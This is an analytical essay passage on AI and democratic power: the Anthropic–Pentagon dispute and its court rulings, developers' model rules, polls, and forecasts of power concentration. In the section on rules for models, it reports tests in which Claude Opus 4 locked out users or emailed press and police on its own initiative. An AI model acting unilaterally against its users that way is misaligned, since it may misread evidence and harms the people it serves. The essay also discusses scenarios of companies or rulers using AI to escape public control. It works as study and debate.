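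In this model, polarization means only an even split, so it doesn't predict more hatred between the two sides. The model also assumes that an elite can move opinion equally easily in either direction and that its messages never backfire, which was not true of Nazi radio. Most importantly, it assumes that the elite needs only a majority. A dictator who feared revolt would probably prefer a large majority to having half the population oppose him, even if it reduced his flexibility.

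### AI as a tool for citizens

Citizens can use the same technology to defend themselves. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews early experiments, including one in which three rounds of conversation with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, with effects that could last two months. Velez and colleagues cite a later review of nine such trials, in which the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations. These results are encouraging, but a government can instruct the same kind of chatbot to mislead people, and most users never see the instructions a chatbot is given.

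AI can also help people talk to one another. In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model suggested more polite wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The conversations then improved, and opponents showed more respect for each other's right to disagree. Another model used people's private opinions to write statements for their group to endorse. Group members preferred these statements to ones written by people, and their views moved closer together.

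Such tools might also reduce the isolation that Ova blames on personalised news feeds. The petition experiments provide some evidence that AI could help campaigns organise, since it had the most effect on sympathisers, and getting them to act is often a campaign's main difficulty. Governments could also use AI to mobilise their supporters, but opposition groups usually have less money for staff, so cheap AI organisers might help them more.

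None of these trials tested whether AI helps citizens monitor officials. It plausibly could, since a local journalist could use a model to read thousands of contracts and flag unusual ones, a job that once took a team. This would work only where governments publish the contracts and where courts, newspapers or elections can hold officials accountable for what the journalist finds.

Citizens could monitor the chatbots as well. Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes, as Velez and colleagues suggest. This could work even on a state's own chatbot. But the testers would need somewhere to publish the results, and the Beijing experiment suggests they would also have to get people interested in reading them. In an American Economic Association summary of that research, Yang said that people need to be told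 where to look.

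## What AI developers and governments have done

Outside checks on AI work only if developers and governments tolerate them. Both made many promises about AI in 2025 and 2026. Statements are easy to make, and written rules are easy to keep until someone powerful wants them dropped, so what developers and governments did when a limit was hard to keep is more informative. The clearest example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

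### Two limits the Pentagon rejected

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The defence department gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the department also made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision.

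In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which left open the possibility of allowing that use later. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

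The limits existed only in the contract, so they were weaker than the dispute over them suggests. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The department could have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. Anthropic's real leverage was over the next model, which it could train differently or decline to supply.

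### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

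Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to finish. Hegseth also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial dealings with the company. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others began cutting ties with it within days. The Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic as a risk was dated 3 March. Yet on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new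 model for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the military agreement was worth. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Hegseth had described most of the measures at the meeting, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking when it refused.

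### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Older procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
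| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless, because Anthropic was able to respond later |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

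In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the department was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She relied heavily on timing. The two limits had applied for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

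The government had already narrowed that order in court. Hegseth's original post had told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, but *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances from Justice Department lawyers that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who accepted that Anthropic's intentions were probably noble but held that they made no difference. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that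 the law targets deceptive sabotage and that the majority's reading would let the department threaten Anthropic's replacement in the same way.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

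The rulings are evidence on whether institutions can restrain a government against its will. A court suspended the president's order within a month, but the appeals judges had refused to suspend the other designation in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning, which weighed one company's money against the management of military AI during an active war. Courts may be least willing to limit a government's use of AI in wartime, when governments tend to want the most freedom to use it. Few people under surveillance could also afford years of litigation, as Anthropic could.

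### An elected government or a private company

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and a company able to veto the surveillance of Americans could later veto something voters badly wanted. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed making the department call for permission for each exception. Katsas worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case in ordinary business terms, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its contracts but shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of something the military can't do without.

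Anthropic replied that it had never tried to direct operations, that it was declining to sell its product for two purposes, and that the department could buy from someone else. Henderson took a similar view, describing the company's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

Much depends on the word "lawful", because a government can help to change the law, and the law doesn't cover some subjects. An election gives a president authority over the army, but mass surveillance could help that president avoid losing the next election. The company's limit is therefore easiest to defend where the government would use AI on the people who are supposed to control it. The government's case is stronger for weapons aimed at foreign armies. The public had no direct part in either side's decision. Congress could settle the questions of surveillance and weapons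 by passing a law, which would be more democratic than a contract.

### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. It also argued that running the models in its own cloud, with its own safeguards, would protect these limits better than a contract alone. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

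Anthropic's refusal thus cost the department a supplier it admired but left it with AI. This is an important difference between developers and soldiers. An army can become unusable when a large minority of its soldiers refuse an order, whereas a government needs only one capable AI supplier to agree. If there are $n$ suppliers and each would refuse with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is

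$$r^n$$

If four suppliers are each 70% likely to refuse and decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 24%. The real chance may be lower, because punishing the first company to refuse gives the others a reason to agree. A government could also avoid needing a supplier by running a model that anyone can download.

AI companies still depend on their staff, and engineers can influence what their company sells as long as they are hard to replace. In California, 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned in a legal brief that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the Washington case.

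One dispute can show that a large developer was willing to risk billions of dollars over such limits and that a government was willing to penalize it, but not how often either would happen. The public hears about a refusal that ends in court but rarely about a company that quietly accepts the same terms. Anthropic may also have expected to gain something from refusing, such as the loyalty of its staff and of customers who care about privacy. It might have behaved differently under a different president or with a weaker product.

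### Rules written for the models

Besides restricting customers by contract, developers write rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, addresses the public's loss of leverage. It says that seizing power illegitimately has always taken "many human hands", including those of soldiers, officials, employees and ordinary citizens. Claude is meant to refuse to help with such a seizure, as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

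To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider three things:

- whether the methods are widely accepted as fair, like winning an election, or involve fraud, force or getting round the constitution
- whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the resulting power to account
- whether those involved act openly or depend on secrecy.

The constitution forbids Claude from helping with the most extreme and clearly illegitimate attempts to concentrate power, whatever the argument for doing so. It also says that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change to allow them. This goes beyond the proposal to guard against coups by requiring military AI to obey the law. A government insisting on "all lawful uses" would object to the constitution's approach, because it leaves a company's model to judge whether a lawful request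 is legitimate.

The constitution also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown by Anthropic, even when Claude refuses to help. There are good reasons for this, because present training methods are imperfect, but retraining could remove the refusal, as it could in military AI. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. In an example from the California case, the general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to enable the uses it needed. That was probably sensible, but the same kind of adjustment could weaken a refusal that protects the public.

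In the 2025 version of its published rules for its models, OpenAI prohibits them from helping with mass surveillance or persecution and says it won't allow uses that erode participation in civic life. Companies can withdraw such commitments. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Whether models follow rules like these has to be tested. In May 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a computer, instructions to take the initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. It frequently locked the user out or emailed the press and the police. A model can therefore do more than refuse, which is alarming because it might misread the evidence. But those tests involved offences such as faking the results of a drug trial. Someone planning to seize power could divide the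 work into thousands of ordinary tasks, such as drafting a staff list or scheduling a troop movement, and no single copy of the model would be given the whole plan. A convincing test would have to include plans divided in this way and cover the versions of the models that governments use.

### Amodei and his critics

Amodei had published the thinking behind Anthropic's two limits a month before the deadline. His January 2026 essay describes four ways AI could help someone seize or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments and AI companies. He would forbid democracies to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. He considers autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder cases, because a democracy may need them to defend itself, and asks for strict oversight.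 Anthropic's conduct in February, including its willingness to go on selling to the military, fits the essay fairly well.

The essay is more cautious about controls on companies. It calls voluntary measures an obvious choice and asks governments to impose no more burden than necessary, since rules often backfire. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by the same author, goes further. It calls for the ability to slow AI progress deliberately and argues that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

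On 25 November, the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at rival companies objected to a common view inside Anthropic that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. A slide from several years earlier, made public in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that his essays constantly call for democratic control of AI. An old slide and claims from anonymous rivals are weak evidence of what he believes now. His denial is also limited evidence because it is only his own statement, and a company's staff can hold views that its chief executive rejects.

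Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build a machine that replaces human labour at all, and that no public has agreed to that. When Anthropic and a non-profit organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's rules, they asked how to adjust the product, and the company decided what to do with the answers. Lovely also cites a February interview in which Amodei imagined representative governments contributing to Claude's constitution but said he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are so slow. Asked on CBS in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei said he might accept joint oversight by several elected governments, after "the work of years". He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

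Lovely is right that nobody held a vote on building advanced AI, but people rarely vote on a technology before companies build it, and elected legislatures could have stopped AI development and haven't. Whether their inaction counts as consent depends partly on whether voters knew what the companies were trying to build. Lovely's objection is stronger for AI than for earlier technologies because, if AI meant that nobody needed the public anymore, the public might be unable to reverse the decision later. Lovely is confident that people would vote no, and surveys can at least partly test that claim.

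### Could a company overpower a state?

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the G7 leaders in June 2026. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers whether one of their companies could become stronger than a government. She argues that the top developers are now only months apart, but that if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability.

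An invented example gives the scale. If ability, on some measure, doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its rivals has a lead of

$$2^{3/12}\approx1.19$$

or about 19%. If it doubles every month, the same three months give

$$2^{3}=8$$

so the leader's systems are eight times as capable. The police and the army might then need this company's AI to defend against threats that only AI could stop. If the company had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, the government would be full of agents working for someone else. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

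Cotra proposes two rules. Developers would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, which would stop them from building up a secret lead. They would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and guard against tampering, much as the proposals against coups recommend. An independent body would check both. Mythos illustrates a drawback of the first rule. A company that discovers its model is very good at finding security flaws may want to use it, and let defenders use it, before attackers can buy it. Under Cotra's rule, the company would have to either sell the model to everyone or not use it at all.

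The events of February suggest that no company has such power now. The government drove away some of Anthropic's customers with two social media posts and threatened to use the law to take its product. One reader of Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise the developers, with the executive choosing what the AI is loyal to. That requires only that officials notice in time, which they fail to do in Cotra's scenario because progress is so fast. The public would gain little from either outcome if the winner no longer needed its cooperation. As long as companies and the state can obstruct each other, both have some reason to seek allies, who for now include judges, customers and voters.

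### Laws that bind governments

Contracts and company rules matter less where the law already forbids a use. The European Union's AI Act contains some of the broadest prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority.

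The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption covers much of what a government would need to rule without public consent. A government might also describe monitoring protesters as national security, although European courts could reject that description.

American law leaves a different gap in the protection of location data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get the history of someone's movements from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. AI could combine purchased records into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives without anyone breaking the law, which is the main practical reason why "all lawful uses" would not rule out mass surveillance.

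A US defence department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires weapons systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. If the department loosened the directive, a contract that permits whatever law and policy permit would also become looser, even if its wording stayed the same.

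### The Paris Call

International promises are even vaguer. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and that the signatories share a duty to protect citizens while encouraging wide adoption. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron's three aims at the Paris talks were independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

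The signatories of the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts and mechanisms for shutting systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement for lacking enforcement power. The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign it, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers.

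Testing and incident alerts mainly address AI that fails or that criminals misuse. They would do less to stop a government from misusing AI that works well, because officials would have no reason to report their own successful surveillance as an incident. A shutdown mechanism could stop such a system only if someone outside the government had the power to trigger it.

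## Surveys and forecasts

No electorate has voted on the Paris Call or on the rules that companies write for their models, but pollsters have asked about AI often enough to give a rough idea of how people would vote. Forecasters have also begun to estimate the probability that a handful of people will end up deciding everything, regardless of public opinion.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a similar September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a survey organisation. Both polls included questions about the speed of AI development.

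| Speed of AI development | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |

In the Pew figures, reported in Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 16% of people chose none of these answers. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone chose one, and the majority was nearly the same size as in Pew's.

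*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development.

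People are much less sure that anyone will do what they want. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of those in the Pew survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats have become more sceptical of the government than Republicans are, reversing the earlier pattern. Some of this distrust probably reflects who is in office. The question about "human control" also doesn't specify which humans, so even a dictator's perfectly obedient police drones would count as being under human control.

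Forty-nine percent of Americans use chatbots, which counts as consent if consent means everyday cooperation. But using a product is weak evidence of approving of it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% had used it despite having little or no trust in it. Some of them may use it only because their colleagues do.

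Lovely was confident that people would vote against building a machine to replace human labour. These polls support him only in part, because someone who thinks AI development is too fast may want it slowed, not stopped. The polls also cover only one country. People elsewhere have no vote on what American or Chinese developers build, even if they lose their jobs to it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

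In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

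The second condition makes consent a separate requirement. Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, the public could refuse it, perhaps because people did not want to depend on its owners. The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, or whether the public of one country could give it for everyone else. In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept a safe system with people who would accept none, and the institute is campaigning for the ban. Still, none of these results clearly shows strong buy-in. In the AP-NORC poll, only 35% thought the pace of even present development was about right or too slow.

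The statement had no legal force, and developers carried on. The White House responded to the growing alarm with a lunch on 29 September 2026, where the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the document recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

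### What politicians have done with these worries

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find the speeches about AI and work and to classify what the speakers wanted done. Even in 2026, such speeches made up less than 1% of the total.

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
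|---|---|---|
| Support adoption | 55.2% | Help for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy |
| Regulate or restrict | 21.8% | Worker representation, limits on monitoring, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Train workers | 20.6% | Reskilling, lessons in using AI |
| Compensate workers | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours |

Compensation is similar to the redistribution in the formal models, but politicians hardly mention it. The figure slightly understates politicians' interest, because Chueri and Törnberg count robot taxes as regulation. There have also been few losses to compensate so far. Politicians may not discuss payments until many voters have lost their jobs. According to the theory of automation and repression, that might be late, because redistribution costs owners more as automation advances.

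Parties differ mostly over whether to restrain the technology. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats see an opportunity and want to speed up adoption. The radical left wants restrictions, greens are evenly split, and social democrats lean towards adoption but worry about its effects. Surprisingly, radical right parties side with the mainstream right on AI in parliament, although earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. These workers may therefore be electing politicians who do not share their concerns.

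Governing parties also speak more favourably about AI than opposition parties, even after adjusting for ideology, country and year. One would expect this if holding office makes politicians care more about growth and revenue, though governments tend to sound optimistic about most things. Speeches can also differ from legislation. The European Union passed its AI Act in the same period, while many of its members' parliaments were talking mainly about investment.

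In the United States, opponents of AI have targeted data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the building of new AI data centres, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a local permit, so residents can obstruct a developer even if it doesn't need their labour. This gives them leverage, but it weakens once the data centre is built. A company can also look for a more welcoming town, and a national government could overrule the local one.

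After the Democrats won the midterms, Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow data-centre construction. Investors evidently thought that votes could still cost AI companies money. This doesn't show that voters chose the Democrats because of AI. Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

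### Whether payments would win people over

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that payments would be enough even if governments eventually offered them. The study surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported it and employs its author. Only 26% of workers valued their job chiefly for the money, while a third cared most about its purpose or interest, 23% about the company of others and 17% about status. Most said they would leave their job if guaranteed their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it.

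People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system is "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued work for reasons other than money. This fits poorly with models in which an elite keeps the peace through transfers, because a basic income can't replace the non-monetary benefits these people value. However, the survey can't show which came first, since people who already think the system is rigged may for that reason expect AI to damage jobs.

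Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was more likely to take over their job would give up that job for a smaller guaranteed income. The amount they would accept fell by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. General pessimism could again explain both answers. But if the fear itself lowers the amount, people may start settling for less some years before machines can replace them.

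### Anger as a route to power

In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (roughly, "AI populism and the hyper-authoritarian spiral"), published in Le Grand Continent in 2026, Matthew Botvinick argues that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI as an instrument of absolute domination. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the American public's new interest in AI safety and wants federal legislation. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into indignation at AI companies' leaders and at symbols such as data centres.

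In Botvinick's account, the dominant story of the midterm campaign was that a few corrupt oligarchs had captured the government and were imposing their will on "real Americans". Sanders and Bannon, from opposite ends of American politics, told versions of it one after the other at a meeting in Washington in September. Botvinick worries that people focus so much on whether anyone can control AI that they forget to ask who will control the people who use it to govern.

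An employee of an AI company has an interest in redirecting anger away from AI companies. Blocking a data centre is also more than symbolic, for the reasons above. The parliamentary speeches give his prediction little support so far, since such a leader would most likely come from the radical right, which has mostly favoured AI.

A leader can benefit from public hostility to AI without sharing it. He could win an election by attacking the oligarchs who control AI systems, then take command of those systems in the people's name and keep using them. The public would have consented to the change of control, perhaps enthusiastically, without having much say in what followed. Hegseth already made this kind of argument when he complained about "unelected tech executives". He appealed to voters' authority over the company in order to remove a limit on surveillance of those same voters.

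### A 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% probability that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to decide humanity's future. The forecast, published under a pseudonym, first appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone less sure of either should expect a lower number. If the chance of superintelligence this century is 80%, and the chance of reliable control given superintelligence is 60%, the estimate contributes

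$$0.8\times0.6\times0.23\approx0.11$$

or 11%, to the overall risk. (Those two inputs are only for illustration.) Failure to control AI would not make the remainder safe, but the danger there would come mainly from the machines.

Heads of government account for most of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. In the first, a small group already rules and only needs to win the technological race. In the second, the leader contributes control of the state and the company contributes the AI.

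Routes led by a company's chief executive add up to about 8%, which is about a third of the total. The estimate is this low because the company would first have to overcome its own government, which would probably notice the threat and could act against it. The American government's treatment of Anthropic fits this reasoning. Cotra is more worried about companies, and in her scenario officials notice too late.

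The author acknowledges that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can expose a bad assumption, but it can also magnify small differences in judgement. Suppose a route to power has five steps, each of which must succeed. The whole route has a 24% chance of success if each step has a 75% chance, 12% if each has a 65% chance, and 44% if each has an 85% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance for even one step is 65%, 75% or 85%.

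Another post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a more than 50% chance that the present course leads by default to stable autocracy. It argues that jobs could disappear faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond. In the base case of its simulation, the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways.

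The two figures cover different outcomes, so the fact that one is double the other does not show that its author is twice as worried. An autocracy that relied on 10,000 officials and officers would count towards the second figure but not the first. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes the concern more broadly, as power in the hands of very few people and the disempowerment of most others. By that standard, most people could lose their influence even if thousands of shareholders, ministers and generals kept theirs. The chance of rule by 25 people could therefore be low even if the chance that public consent becomes unnecessary is high.

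### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives no single probability for this danger but explains how several processes could combine. A group might use AI to seize an institution, wealth might become so concentrated that its owners could influence or bypass governments, and people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and act together. Each process would make the others easier, and the experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most.

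In its invented scenario, an American company called Apex automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex supplies the council's systems. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger, economic models produced for the council predict disaster, and the plan to block it is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told it is good for the country. By 2035 the executives have no reason to take over openly, though they could.

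Elections continue throughout, but they may matter less because a government chosen every four years can't keep up with an economy that changes completely between votes. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, told Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours that gradual changes like these could leave "a handful of people de facto controlling" the important decisions. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, even that handful may eventually lose control.

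The profile also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI research might not speed up dramatically, or those who fall behind might catch up. Competition could keep putting strong models in ordinary people's hands. Most people who hold power today would also lose if power became concentrated, so they have a reason to prevent it. This last reason resembles the argument that a divided elite protects the public, and it holds only while members of the elite can tell who is winning.

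### Why the numbers leave the question open

Polls record what people want while politicians, employers and armies still need them. Whether rulers could later ignore those wants depends on what the public could still withhold, which polls asking whether AI is moving too fast don't measure. Pollsters could learn a little more by asking people whether they would change their vote over AI, join a strike or refuse to use an official chatbot, but people often misjudge what they would do.

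Even experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are not identical, but 69 years is a very large gap between the answers, and any estimate of when the public loses its leverage must start from a date like these.

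Nor would waiting reveal much about who forecast well. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extreme concentration at 23% and another at 5%. If the century ends without it, that outcome favours the second forecaster by only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.77}\approx1.2$$

to one. If it does happen, the evidence favours the first by 4.6 to one, but by then hardly anyone could act on it. People can also change the odds by reading the forecast. The 8% for company leaders assumes that governments keep watching the companies, and officials who took so low a figure as a reason to relax would make it too low.
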